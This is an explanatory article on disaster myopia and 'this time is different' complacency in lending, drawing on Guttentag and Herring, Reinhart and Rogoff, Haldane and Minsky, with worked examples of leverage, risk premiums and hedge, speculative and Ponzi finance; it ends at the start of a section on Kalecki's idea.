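# Disaster myopia and "this time is different" complacency in financial markets

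## How lenders price rare losses

Disaster myopia is a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare events that cause very large losses, and more so as the last such event recedes into the past. Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, proposed it as one reason why banks had lent so heavily to countries that then could not repay. They call these rare events shocks. Examples include a wave of defaults and a run, in which a bank's depositors all try to withdraw their money at once. If many lenders share the bias, the financial system becomes most fragile after a long period of calm.

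A related belief is that "this time is different" and the old rules about booms and crises no longer apply because something fundamental has changed. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff ironically titled their history of financial crises *This Time Is Different* (2009).

Disaster myopia and "this time is different" thinking both affect how lenders price risk. A bank that thinks a shock is unlikely charges borrowers little for that risk and holds little equity against its loans.

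### Spread, capital and leverage

A bank borrows from depositors and other creditors at one interest rate and lends at a higher one. It uses the difference, called the spread, to pay its costs and cover loans that go bad, and keeps the rest as profit. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, describes how a bank turns many small deposits, which savers can often withdraw at short notice, into fewer, longer-term loans. Borrowers may fail to repay, and depositors may want their money before the borrowers have repaid.

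A bank's capital is the money its shareholders paid in plus the past profits it kept. Farag and colleagues point out that capital is a source of funds, as deposits are, and not money set aside, although people often speak of banks "holding" it. The bank must repay depositors in full but owes its shareholders no fixed sum, so when a borrower defaults, the bank writes down its assets and its capital by the same amount. Once losses exceed capital, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

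Leverage is assets divided by capital. A bank with $100 of assets, $95 of debts and $5 of capital has a leverage of 20. If its assets lose 5 percent of their value, the bank owes the remaining $95 to creditors and has no capital left. In general, the loss that wipes out a bank's capital is one divided by its leverage, or 10 percent at a leverage of 10 and 2.5 percent at 40.

Leverage at large firms rose well past 20 before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Macmillan's *The Financial Crisis of 2007-2008*, a textbook chapter, reports that the investment bank Lehman Brothers had $105 of assets for every $5 of capital in 2004, a leverage of 21. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, found much higher figures by 2007, which are quoted in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*. Citigroup's leverage rose from 18 in 2000 to 32 at the end of 2007, and leverage at the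 five major investment banks reached as much as 40 by one measure. Even these ratios can understate the danger. Williams, of the US Government Accountability Office, told Congress that a firm can also add to its exposure without borrowing, by using derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else).

A bank can also fail before its losses reach the limit. The investment banks had to renew much of their borrowing every day, and creditors stop renewing when they doubt that a bank has enough capital. The bank must then sell assets quickly, usually at a poor price, which further reduces its capital.

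Owners accept this risk because leverage multiplies gains by the same factor as losses. A profit of 0.5 percent of assets is a 10 percent return on capital at a leverage of 20, and a 20 percent return at 40.

### The fair premium for a shock

Ordinary losses are easy to price. Farag and colleagues imagine a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to pay nothing back. To recover its £100 from the other 95, it must charge each borrower slightly more than 5 percent. Such defaults happen every year, so a bank that misjudges how many to expect soon finds out.

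The same reasoning applies to a shock, with the loss spread over years instead of over borrowers:

fair premium per year = probability of the shock in a year × share of the loan lost if it happens

Suppose a class of loans faces a 4 percent chance each year of a shock that would destroy 25 percent of its value. The fair premium is 0.04 × 25 percent, or 1 percentage point a year. On $100 of these loans, the lender collects an extra $1 a year, or $25 over 25 years. Ignoring interest, that equals the loss from the one shock expected in that time, so the lender only breaks even on average. Lenders who dislike large losses will want more than 1 point. Economists call the whole extra return that lenders demand for bearing possible losses the risk premium.

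Two hypothetical banks each have $100 of assets, including $20 of these loans, and $5 of capital. A shock would cost either bank $5, its entire capital. The fair premium on the $20 is 20 cents a year. Both banks charge their borrowers the same interest. The cautious bank sets the 20 cents aside for a future loss and counts a profit of 50 cents, a return of 10 percent on capital. The careless bank includes the 20 cents in its profit and counts 70 cents, a return of 14 percent, so it looks better managed in every year without a shock.

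It can also pass the 20 cents on to borrowers by charging 1 point less on the exposed loans. It then still shows a 10 percent return, and it takes the cautious bank's customers. Guttentag and Herring use this mechanism to answer the usual argument that markets punish lenders who misjudge risk. A shock may come so seldom that banks that ignore it survive for decades, and competition may drive out the prudent ones in the meantime. If the yearly chance of a shock is exactly 4 percent, the probability of ten years in a row without one is about 66 percent, and for 25 years it is about 36 percent.

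Accounting rules have widened the gap between reported and true profit. Under the rules in force in 2013, banks deducted a loan loss only once they had incurred it, but immediately booked as income the interest meant to cover future losses. Farag and colleagues warn that this risks overstating profit in the years before the losses arrive. The International Accounting Standards Board had by then proposed that banks set aside provisions, from the day they grant a loan, for the defaults they expect over the next twelve months. These provisions help with a rare shock only if the bank accepts how likely the shock is.

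The 4 percent is hard to estimate. Guttentag and Herring contrast an economic shock with a flood that covers a plain once in 25 years on average. The land and climate stay much the same, so a record of several hundred years gives a good estimate of the flood's odds. A lender has few past shocks to learn from, and good reason to doubt that they still apply, because the economy's banks, laws and borrowers may all have changed since the last one.

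Much then depends on how far back the lender looks. *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compares estimates from short and long records. UK regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years stress, the same 4 percent chance as above. In 2007 the UK economy's worst growth figure of the previous 25 years was a fall of 1.4 percent, but the average once-in-25-years result over the full historical record was a fall of 3.8 percent. Haldane also priced insurance against a fall in UK share prices, first using only returns from the calm years between October 1998 and June 2007, and then using the long-run record. The error was largest for the rarest losses: the calm-years price was about 45 percent too low for insurance that paid out on any fall, and nearly 90 percent too low for insurance that paid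 out only after prices had halved. The exercise is hypothetical, since Haldane assumed that sellers looked no further back than 1998 and did not compare the result with prices that anyone actually charged.

### A century of calm and crisis

- 1920s and 1930s: No major default interrupted the market for foreign bonds in the United States from 1920 to 1930, but by 1937, as Guttentag and Herring report, 84 percent of the bonds from those years were in some degree of default.
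- 1982: Four decades after the last wave of defaults by countries, Mexico ran out of means to service its bank loans, and many other developing countries followed.
- 1987: After five years of mostly rising share prices, stock markets crashed in October, and UK shares had one of the three worst months in the long record that Haldane examined.
- 1998: Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily and earned very high returns for several years, failed in September, weeks after Russia defaulted.
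- 2007 to 2009: Banks had more than tripled their balance sheets in under nine years when losses on US mortgages set off the most severe financial crisis since the Great Depression.
- 2023: Interest rates rose quickly after more than a decade near historic lows, and in March depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms.

A list like this proves little, because any selection of crises will have some calm between them. Haldane noticed that the crises of 1987, 1998 and 2007 came roughly ten years apart, and wondered whether risk managers take about ten years to start treating a risk as zero, but three dates are too few to tell. A better test would use the whole record, including quiet periods that were not followed by a crisis.

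### Reinhart and Rogoff's record

In *This Time is Different*, a paper that preceded their book of the same name, Reinhart and Rogoff (2008) assembled such a record for government debt. Earlier histories of crises had mostly covered one bubble at a time, and most statistical studies across countries used data starting in 1980. They argue that an event that looks rare in three decades of data may not be rare over a longer period. Their data cover 66 countries that account for about 90 percent of world output, and for some countries go back to the Middle Ages.

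Reinhart and Rogoff's coverage is best from 1800 onwards. For each year, they calculated the percentage of independent countries that were in default on their foreign debts or renegotiating them. Five waves stand out. The first came during the Napoleonic Wars. The second ran from the 1820s to the late 1840s, when at times nearly half the world's countries were in default, including all of Latin America. The third began in the early 1870s and lasted two decades, the fourth ran from the Great Depression to the early 1950s, and the fifth covered the 1980s and 1990s. Lulls of ten or twenty years between waves were common, and a new wave followed each one. They think these long gaps create the illusion that the problem has gone away.

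The five waves of default are good evidence that defaults return, but weaker evidence for disaster myopia, because they provide only a handful of lulls to study and almost any lull will end eventually. The hypothesis also requires that lenders grow more careless as a lull goes on, which a count of defaults cannot show.

Reinhart and Rogoff (2009) use the arguments made in each period as evidence of what lenders believed. Their opening chapter defines the "this time is different" syndrome as the firm belief that financial crises happen to foreigners or earlier generations, and that one's own country is now immune. People who hold this belief think that they are smarter than their predecessors, that they have learned from past mistakes, and that the old rules for valuing assets no longer apply. The chapter gives five cases from the past century.

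| Boom | Why lenders thought it was safe | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to developing countries, 1920s | No more world wars, stable politics, lasting growth, low debts | The largest wave of defaults in history |
| Latin America and other developing regions, 1970s | High commodity prices, low interest rates, skilled officials, and banks as lenders instead of bondholders | Defaults by Mexico and well over a dozen other countries |
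| East and Southeast Asia, 1990s | Careful budgets, stable exchange rates, high growth and saving, no crisis that anyone remembered | Currency collapses and deep recessions from 1997 |
| Latin America, 1990s | Bondholders as lenders instead of banks | Mexico's collapse in 1994 and Argentina's $95 billion default in 2001 |
| United States, 2000s | Globalization, new technology, better monetary policy, a superior financial system, and loans bundled for sale to investors | The crisis of 2007 to 2009 |

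Lenders gave opposite reasons for confidence in the two Latin American booms. In the 1970s they felt safe because the loans came from banks, and a bank with a large loan at stake would watch the borrower closely. Twenty years later they felt safe because the loans came from thousands of bondholders, and a country would hesitate to default if it could hardly renegotiate with so many creditors. While working together at the International Monetary Fund in the early 2000s, Reinhart and Rogoff also heard that Argentina was safe because it had fixed its currency to the dollar, and that Brazil was safe because it had let its currency float.

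In a later essay, *Causes of Financial Crises Past and Present* (2012), Reinhart and Rogoff describe the usual order of events. An innovation appears, such as a steam engine or a new kind of bond. Early investors earn extraordinary returns, others rush in, and banks expand their balance sheets to avoid missing out. As prices keep rising, people conclude that risk is under control and that leverage is always profitable. Before 2007, the Great Moderation, a long fall in the volatility of rich economies, supported that conclusion. Then prices stop rising, and firms that had counted on further gains turn out to have too little capital.

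A weakness of this account is that Reinhart and Rogoff chose booms that ended in collapse and left out those in which people said the same things and no crash followed. "The thinking at the time" is also their own summary, not a survey. And the claim that this time is different is sometimes true. France defaulted nine times between 1500 and 1800 but later stopped being a serial defaulter, so at some point a lender who thought France had changed was right. Reinhart and Rogoff accept that countries can outgrow default on government debt, but they were surprised to find no sign that rich countries outgrow banking crises.

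### Where the explanations part

Suppose that before a crisis, lenders were charging a premium of a quarter of a point when the fair premium was a full point. This could have several explanations. The lenders may once have known the right premium but charged less as their memory of the last shock faded. Or the premium may have been right when they learned it, but the long calm then encouraged borrowers to take on more fragile kinds of debt, so the risk rose while the premium stayed the same. The lenders may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the years they had seen, or they may have known the danger and ignored it because they received bonuses every year and the loss would fall on somebody else. The economy may also have really become safer, making a low premium reasonable until some new danger arrived.

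These explanations can be true together. Haldane blamed the failures of 2007 and 2008 on disaster myopia, bad incentives and links between banks that no single bank could see. But the explanations call for different remedies. A reminder of past crises may help bankers who have forgotten them, but it won't help those whose pay depends on ignoring them. A study of any crisis therefore has to establish whether lenders forgot earlier ones, whether debt itself changed, whether lenders reasoned well or did what their pay rewarded, or whether the world had become safer.

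## Disaster myopia as a failure of memory

Forgetting can explain a premium that is too low only if lenders once understood the danger better. In a 1984 article, *Credit Rationing and Financial Disorder*, Guttentag and Herring described how lenders could lose that understanding. They applied the idea to international banks in their 1986 essay.

### Risk and uncertainty

Their argument starts from a distinction that goes back to the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight. Under pure risk, people know the probability of an event with complete confidence, while under pure uncertainty they know nothing about that probability. Most events lie between the two.

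A person can learn a probability by understanding the mechanism or by counting past cases. Someone who understands a fair coin knows it has an even chance of landing heads, even if nobody has tossed it before. Counting works only while whatever produces the cases stays the same. Neither method helps lenders much with shocks, because nobody understands an economy as well as a coin, and past shocks are few and soon out of date. Suppose a certain kind of shock comes once in 25 years on average, and new laws, new kinds of loan or a new currency system transform banking every 20 years. About 44 percent of those 20-year periods would contain no shock, and most of the others would contain only one.

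Guttentag and Herring argue that the assumption of rational expectations does not hold for events too rare to learn from. Economists who use it, as they often do, assume that people with money at stake make estimates that are right on average, because mistakes are costly and people learn from them. Guttentag and Herring cite Robert Lucas, one of the assumption's chief proponents, who had accepted that it does not apply under uncertainty. Since economic theory gave little idea of what lenders would believe, they turned to psychology.

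### Two mental shortcuts

The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran ten experiments on it with 1,500 subjects, who tended to use it even when they could have worked out the odds. It often gives good answers, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. But recall also depends on other things, including how long ago the last example occurred.

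The threshold heuristic means treating a probability as zero once it falls below some low level. It saves attention, which Guttentag and Herring count among a manager's scarcest resources. A bank could not discuss every disaster that might befall it. Psychologists had already used the same idea to explain why people refuse to insure against unlikely hazards. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found support for both heuristics when they surveyed 3,000 households in areas prone to floods or earthquakes.

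The two heuristics together produce disaster myopia. As a shock recedes, lenders recall it less easily and lower their estimate of the odds of another, until the estimate falls below the threshold and they stop thinking about the danger. The evidence for the heuristics came from experimental subjects and homeowners, so Guttentag and Herring had to assume that banks make the same mistake, even though banks have analysts, records and committees that households lack.

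### How the premium fades

The loans in the earlier example have a 4 percent chance each year of a shock that destroys 25 percent of their value, so the fair premium is 1 percentage point a year. Suppose lenders judge this risk correctly just after a shock, but the probability they perceive halves with every eight years that pass without another. They treat any probability below 1 percent as zero. The real probability stays at 4 percent.

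perceived probability after *t* quiet years = 4 percent × ½^(*t*/8), or zero once that is below 1 percent

| Quiet years since the last shock | Perceived probability | Premium charged (points a year) | Shortfall from the fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 2.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1.4% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.0% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

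On $100 of loans, a lender who resets the premium each year collects about $9.30 over 25 years without a shock, compared with $25 at the fair rate. If the shock then arrives, it destroys $25 of loans, and the premiums collected cover little more than a third of that loss. The premium can reach zero without an unusually long calm, because with a true chance of 4 percent a year, 17 years pass without a shock about half the time.

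Availability alone would never reduce the premium to zero. After 24 quiet years, lenders would still perceive a probability of 0.5 percent and charge an eighth of a point. With the threshold, they would treat that probability as zero and charge nothing. They would still charge nothing if they learned that the danger had risen by half, because their new estimate of 0.75 percent would also be below the threshold. The rate of forgetting in this example is invented, since Guttentag and Herring did not estimate one.

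### Lending to developing countries before 1982

Their main case is the international lending that ended in August 1982. During the 1970s, the big banks of the rich countries greatly expanded their loans abroad, mostly in dollars or other foreign currencies. Such loans carry a risk that domestic loans do not. A Mexican factory could earn plenty of pesos and still miss its payments if Mexico had no dollars to exchange for them. Guttentag and Herring use the term "transfer shock" for when a country suddenly becomes unable or unwilling to convert local money. Such a shock can stop payment on every foreign loan in the country at once, however sound the individual borrowers are.

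US rules took little account of this. The law limited how much of its capital a national bank could lend to any one borrower, but regulators treated each company or agency in a foreign country as a separate borrower if it had its own means of repayment. No limit applied to the country as a whole.

In December 1982, the nine largest internationally active US banks had loans to Brazil equal to 48.8 percent of their capital on average, and loans to Mexico equal to 45.2 percent, or roughly $14 billion and $13 billion in total. Losing half of both would have cost them 47 percent of their capital. Eight of the ten largest US banks had lent more than their equity to five countries that were struggling to pay (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia), and three of them had lent more than twice their equity. The nine internationally active banks had an even larger exposure to Japan, at 73.3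 percent of capital, so a large exposure was not itself a sign of carelessness.

The loans had looked both safe and profitable. In a survey by the Group of 30, a body of senior bankers and officials, two-thirds of banks said they earned more on international than on domestic lending. Citibank's losses from 1971 to 1980 averaged 0.29 percent of its foreign loans and 0.70 percent of its domestic loans, according to a 1981 article in which Jack Guenther, a senior vice-president of the bank, argued that no global debt crisis was looming. But those ten years had no wave of sovereign defaults. If the rates are yearly averages, the gap of 0.41 percentage points adds up to about 10 percent over 25 years. A single shock in that time that destroyed more than a tenth of the foreign loans would have pushed their loss rate above that of domestic loans.

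Banks did not always end up lending where they had meant to. Early in 1982, a large Japanese bank gave Guttentag and Herring a list of the countries for which it had set its largest lending quotas and a list of those to which it had lent the most. The United States, West Germany and Canada headed the first list, and Mexico, Brazil and Italy headed the second. Only Canada was in the top five of both. This is partly because countries borrow abroad when they spend more than they earn, so those that want the most money are rarely the ones a cautious bank would choose.

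Loan prices give a more direct view of what lenders believed. The economist Sebastian Edwards estimated the probability of default that lenders perceived for five Latin American countries from 1976 to 1980, using the interest rates banks charged above their own cost of funds. The perceived probability rose significantly only for Venezuela. It edged up for Brazil and fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay. Guttentag and Herring think that the true probability was, if anything, rising over those years. Debts were growing, and most of the loans had floating rates that banks reset every three to six months, so borrowers bore the effect of a jump in world interest rates. Their view is plausible, but it remains a judgment because Edwards measured only the perceived probability.

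By the 1970s, most of the bankers who remembered the defaults of the 1930s had retired or died. Those who knew the history could tell themselves that it no longer applied, because the International Monetary Fund (IMF) now existed to lend to countries in financial difficulty.

Yet many people saw the danger. Cheng (1977), writing in the *Economic Review* of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, described a US Senate subcommittee's concern that bank lending to countries with deficits might threaten financial stability. Guttentag and Herring themselves warned in May 1980 that the chance of a wave of defaults had probably risen, and a year later they debated the question with Guenther in a bankers' magazine. Given these warnings, the theory that banks forgot has to mean that bankers knew of the earlier defaults but gave them almost no weight when they set prices.

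### Why banks did not find out

Better information might have corrected the bias. Banks often lent without adequate figures for what a country already owed other lenders, and they underestimated the chance that several large borrowers would get into trouble at the same time. Guttentag and Herring give three reasons why banks did not seek more information.

Many banks expected to withdraw before a crisis. They made short-term loans so that they could decline to renew them if a country's prospects worsened, and Citibank's annual report for 1981 presented short maturities as a way of reducing country risk. A bank that can withdraw within six months has little reason to study the risk of a crisis over twenty years. One well-informed bank may escape this way, leaving its share of the debt to others. But a country can seldom repay much of its debt at short notice, so its creditors cannot all withdraw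 at once. If many try, they bring on the crisis they hoped to avoid and have to wait longer for repayment than they had planned.

Banks also expected governments to rescue them. A government would probably help a bank that failed along with all its rivals but might not help one that failed alone, so it made sense for each bank to keep its capital and country exposures close to those of other banks.

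Loan officers also gained income and influence from the revenue from new loans, and a consultant told Guttentag and Herring that most large US banks tied bonuses to annual results. By the time a loan failed, the officer who had made it might be working for another bank.

Guttentag and Herring acknowledge that any of these three conditions would lead to too much lending even among bankers who knew the odds exactly. In their theory, the conditions also keep the bias alive, because they make the information that would correct it seem not worth acquiring.

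### Competition and late correction

Competition spread the bias to banks that might have resisted it, because a bank that charged the full premium lost customers. From 1973 to 1980, an average of 66 financial institutions a year entered the international loan market for the first time. In the Group of 30 survey, 70 percent of respondents rated aggressive pricing by newcomers as a very important pressure on spreads.

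As spreads narrowed, banks could maintain their return on capital by holding less capital. For example, a bank with $100 of assets, $5 of capital and a profit of 50 cents earns a return of 10 percent. If competition cuts the profit to 40 cents, the bank can restore that return by reducing its capital to $4, ignoring the interest on the extra dollar of debt. Its leverage rises from 20 to 25, and a loss of 4 percent of assets, rather than 5 percent, is now enough to make it insolvent. Once other banks have done the same, market prices reflect the thinner capital, and banks have to cut capital again to maintain their return when spreads next fall. So in Guttentag and Herring's account, a long calm reduces what banks charge for risk and also leaves them with less capital to absorb losses. The two economists thought bank supervisors were likely to share the banks' disaster myopia.

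Bad news may not stop the process. People who have made a large commitment are reluctant to accept evidence that it was unwise, and may ignore the evidence or explain it away. Psychologists call the underlying discomfort cognitive dissonance. Guttentag and Herring suspect that it affected bankers in the months before August 1982. An IMF report found that every developing country without oil exports that renegotiated its bank debts between 1978 and 1983 had first seen a very rapid rise in bank lending. Some of the later loans paid for capital flight, as residents who had lost faith in their governments moved money abroad. The banks should have noticed, because some of that money came back to them as deposits from the same countries.

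However, a bank might also keep lending without deceiving itself about the danger. Guttentag and Herring describe a "quicksand" effect, in which a bank with a large loan to a struggling country lends more in the hope of saving what it is already owed.

### The foreign bonds of the 1920s

Guttentag and Herring see the same pattern in the foreign bonds that Americans bought in the 1920s. They cite a book by the economist Ilse Mintz for their figure of 84 percent in default by 1937, but judging by her own calculations, that is probably too high for the decade's bonds as a whole. Mintz (1951), in *The Default Index*, calculated the share of money lent at each date that went to borrowers in partial or total default at the end of 1937. The share averaged 19 percent for bonds issued in the business cycle of 1920 to 1923, 34 percent for 1923 to 1927 and 57 percent for 1927 to 1929. Leaving out Canada,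 which rarely defaulted, raises these figures, but even then the share reached 90 percent only at its peak, late in the decade. The quarterly series in FRED's *Default Index of Foreign Government Bonds Publicly Offered in United States*, an online version of her data, stays below 35 percent from the start of 1920 to the first quarter of 1922.

Mintz's results are more useful to the theory than the 84 percent. Her index tracks the quality of new loans during the calm, and quality fell steeply while no borrower was missing an interest payment. The fall can't be explained only by early borrowers having more time to repay before the Depression, because Mintz counted even a fully repaid loan as bad if the borrower later defaulted on any other debt, which made the early years look worse. Since most defaulting countries stopped full payment on all their bonds together, the rise in the index largely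 reflects a shift in new lending towards countries that would later default.

It is less clear whether fading memory caused the decline. In *Deterioration in the Quality of Foreign Bonds Issued in the United States* as a whole, Mintz attributes the decline to the upswing in American financial activity. She also found that domestic lending had deteriorated in the same years. Of the US domestic bonds outstanding in December 1931, 18.6 percent of those issued from 1920 to 1922 were in default or about to be, compared with 31.8 percent of those issued in 1927 and 1928. Life insurers charged lower interest on city mortgages in the later 1920s than earlier in the decade, although they were lending more against each property. Forgetting foreign governments' defaults can hardly explain careless mortgage lending at home, so either many kinds of lender were forgetting many kinds of loss at once, or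 the boom was making them optimistic.

An older case raises the same doubt. In the fourteenth century, Edward III of England defaulted and ruined the three largest banks in Florence. In the fifteenth, the Medici bank wrote strict bans on lending to rulers into the agreements that set up its branches, but then made exceptions. It lent heavily to Charles the Bold of Burgundy and Edward IV of England, whose defaults contributed to its decline. Guttentag and Herring explain that rulers brought a bank other profitable business and usually repaid while their debts were small, so it was easy to assume they would keep repaying. This looks more like giving too much weight to recent success than forgetting an old disaster.

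### Neglected risks

In *Neglected Risks*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) build a theory on that second mistake. They start from another of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, that people judge an outcome likely when it is representative of what they have just seen. After a run of good news about house prices, investors think mostly about a continuing boom, because it resembles the news more than a crash does.

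Their measure of representativeness is a ratio:

representativeness of an outcome = its probability after the latest news ÷ its probability before that news

The outcome with the highest ratio is the one whose chances have improved most in relative terms, but it may not be the most likely. In the model, investors then multiply the odds of the less representative outcome by δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. Their beliefs are correct when δ is 1, and they forget the less representative outcome entirely when δ is 0.

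Suppose a pool of mortgages will pay $100 if things go well and $60 if they go badly, and investors initially put the chance of the bad outcome at 20 percent. Then one piece of good news arrives, and the model's rule for rational updating cuts that chance to 10 percent. The probability of the good outcome has risen from 80 to 90 percent, a ratio of about 1.1, while the ratio for the bad outcome is 0.5. The good outcome is the representative one because its ratio is higher. The correct odds of the bad outcome are now 1 to 9, but with a δ of 0.25, investors perceive odds of 1 to 36, a probability of about 2.7 percent.

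The news was real and justified some optimism, but investors underestimated the probability of the bad outcome by a factor of almost four. The effect on lending can be even larger, because the model's investors accept possible losses only if they think the chance of default is below a fixed limit, such as one set by an institution's risk rules. With a limit of 5 percent, investors with correct beliefs would buy only debt that was safe in either outcome, so the owner of the mortgages could borrow $60. The biased investors would pay about $98.90 for a promise of $100 that is worth $96.

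The same bias later produces a panic. A few pieces of bad news among many good ones do not change which outcome is representative, so investors dismiss them as noise. In the extreme case where δ is close to zero, investors reverse their view as soon as bad news is frequent enough to raise the rational estimate of a loss. In the mortgage example, that takes slightly more than one bad item for every nine good ones. With one bad item and eight good ones, the rational estimate rises only from 10 to about 11 percent, but the biased investors go from ignoring the loss to thinking it certain. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in 2008, when investors shrugged off the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns but panicked six months later after Lehman Brothers failed. Real investors are unlikely to swing from one certainty to the other, and Gennaioli and colleagues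 present their model as a rudimentary version of the idea.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer later developed this approach under the name diagnostic expectations. A feature is diagnostic of a group if it is much more common in that group than elsewhere, as red hair is among the Irish. People tend to exaggerate how common such features are in the group. In the usual version of the model, an investor's forecast equals the rational forecast plus some multiple of its latest change. If good news raises the rational forecast of growth from 2 to 3 percent and the multiple is one half, the investor expects 3.5 percent.

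In Guttentag and Herring's theory of disaster myopia, time alone can bias investors, because every quiet year makes the last shock harder to recall. In the model of Gennaioli and colleagues, a period in which the rational estimate doesn't change produces no bias, because every ratio equals 1. Investors go wrong when conditions have recently improved. A dull decade should therefore be more dangerous than a short boom if memory is the problem, and less dangerous if representativeness is. The neglected event also need not be rare in the later theory, since investors can overlook a fairly likely loss if recent news has made it less likely than before.

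### Why a shock does not settle the matter

Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can demonstrate that banks are too exposed to a shock of unknown probability, even after the shock has happened. They add that nobody can demonstrate disaster myopia either, and that it is only one possible cause of such exposure.

A shock can occur even if it was unlikely. If the chance of a shock is 4 percent a year, the probability of at least one in 25 years is about 64 percent. At 1 percent a year, it is about 22 percent. So a shock within 25 years is some evidence that lenders who assumed 1 percent were wrong, but they may have been right and unlucky.

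Repeated government defaults do not by themselves prove disaster myopia, because lenders may have charged enough to cover the losses. In *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo*, Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch (2019) collected 266,000 monthly prices of governments' foreign-currency bonds traded in London and New York from 1815 to 2016. Even including defaults and wars, the bonds returned an average of more than 6 percent a year after inflation, 3 to 4 percentage points more than US or British government bonds. Investors in these bonds therefore earned enough over the two centuries to cover their losses. However, the average could conceal premiums that were too high after each crisis and too low before the next, and the finding does not cover the lenders of the 1970s, who were mostly banks making loans.

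To avoid relying on hindsight, Guttentag and Herring also examined a danger that had not yet caused a general crisis. Large US banks had come to depend on short-term borrowing, much of it from other banks, that creditors could withdraw at the first rumour. Continental Illinois had financed 82.5 percent of its long-term assets this way when creditors ran in May 1984. Just before the run, 66 other banks each had claims on it larger than their own capital. Morgan Guaranty, at 81.6 percent, was almost as dependent. Yet the failure did not spread, and Guttentag and Herring expected banks to change little, because no run had spread widely from bank to bank since the 1930s. In 2007 and 2008, creditors stopped renewing short-term loans to many institutions at once. The warning was a good one, but we cannot tell from a crisis 21 years later how probable such a crisis was in 1986.

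Proponents of the disaster myopia theory compare their position to that of doctors who could recognise a disease by its symptoms long before they had a test for its cause. Missing information is one symptom, since a bank that has never measured an exposure has probably not thought about the odds of a loss on it. Relying on symptoms makes the theory reasonable as a diagnosis but hard to refute. A crisis after a long calm seems to confirm it, and if no crisis comes, its proponents can say that the shock has not arrived yet.

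A fair test has to examine beliefs and prices during the calm years between shocks. If memory is at work, lenders should charge a smaller premium for the same risk as the years pass, and those who lived through the last shock should stay cautious for longer than those who did not. A falling premium would not be decisive, because a lender who reasoned correctly from each quiet year would also lower the estimate of the risk, as Guttentag and Herring admit in a footnote. Comparing lenders with and without experience of the shock provides stronger evidence, as long as both groups have access to the same records.

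## Minsky's view that calm builds up fragile debt

Even a lender who remembers the last shock perfectly can charge too little if the danger has grown since then. The American economist Hyman Minsky (1919–1996) argued that the danger grows during a long calm because prosperity moves an economy from safe to fragile financing. He called this the financial instability hypothesis. *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* (Minsky, 1986) examines several crises in detail, and the eight-page paper *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) summarizes the theory.

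Minsky's followers usually shorten his view to "stability is destabilizing". The Levy Economics Institute, where he spent his last years, opens its summary, *Minsky Crisis*, with those words. The wording dates back to at least 1975, when Minsky wrote in *John Maynard Keynes* (reprinted as Minsky, 2008) that "Stability—even of an expansion—is destabilizing", because adventurous financing pays off for those who try it first and others follow. Just before this, he remarked that people's memory of the last disaster fades, so he accepted part of the disaster myopia theory. In a 1978 essay included in *Can “It” Happen Again?*, Minsky (1982) limited the claim to economies with capitalist finance and a history of booms and slumps.

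### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky sorted borrowers by comparing the payments they must make on set dates with the income they expect but may not receive. A hedge borrower's income covers all payments due (the name has nothing to do with hedge funds). A speculative borrower can pay the interest but not all of the principal, and so has to replace old loans with new ones. A Ponzi borrower cannot pay even the interest, and has to borrow more or sell assets.

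Suppose three firms each owe $100 at 5 percent interest and must repay $10 of principal a year, so each has to pay $15 in the first year. Their yearly incomes are $16, $8 and $4. The interest rate on the whole debt then rises to 9 percent, so each has to pay $19.

| Income | At 5 percent | At 9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | Hedge: pays everything and keeps $1 | Speculative: pays the interest and $7 of principal, refinances $3 |
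| $8 | Speculative: pays the interest and $3 of principal, refinances $7 | Ponzi: is $1 short of the interest, so debt grows to $101 |
| $4 | Ponzi: is $1 short of the interest, so debt grows to $101 | Ponzi: is $5 short of the interest, so debt grows to $105 |

Whether the firm with an income of $8 can repay its debt depends on the interest rate. If lenders keep refinancing it at 5 percent, it will be free of debt in about 20 years, but at 9 percent it will never clear the debt. The firm with an income of $4 would owe about $113 after ten years at 5 percent and about $176 at 9 percent.

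The example assumes the new rate applies to all of the debt at once. If the loans had fixed rates, the firm with $16 would have nothing to refinance, so the change would not affect it. The other two would pay 9 percent on any new money they had to borrow. This is why Minsky thought a central bank could largely ignore interest rates in an economy of hedge borrowers, but not in one where many borrowers depend on refinancing.

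Higher interest rates can also make a borrower insolvent by reducing the present value of distant income. Suppose a developer owes $100 on a building that should sell for $200 in twelve years. Discounted at 5 percent, that sale is worth about $111 today, which is more than the debt, but at 9 percent it is worth only about $71. Minsky called this a present value reversal. He argued that it does not threaten hedge borrowers, because their expected income exceeds their payments in every period and is therefore worth more than those payments at any discount rate.

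Ponzi finance in Minsky's sense need not be fraudulent, although the term comes from Charles Ponzi, a Boston swindler who paid earlier depositors with the money of later ones. A company that borrows to build a power station earns nothing from it until it opens, and may have to borrow more to pay the interest in the meantime. Minsky thought every long project with an uncertain return resembled Ponzi finance to some extent.

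One line in the 1992 paper contradicts these definitions. Minsky explains that speculative borrowers must roll over their debts, then lists governments with short-term debts, companies that issue commercial paper (short-term IOUs) and banks as "typically hedge units". But a bank's depositors can withdraw their money long before its borrowers repay. His 1978 essay states that "Banks are speculative finance units", and his 1975 book that bankers "are always speculators". "Hedge" in the 1992 paper is almost certainly a slip.

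### Where the money to pay debts comes from

A single firm can work out whether its income will cover its payments, but whether all firms together can cover theirs depends on how much they invest. Minsky took this idea from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki.

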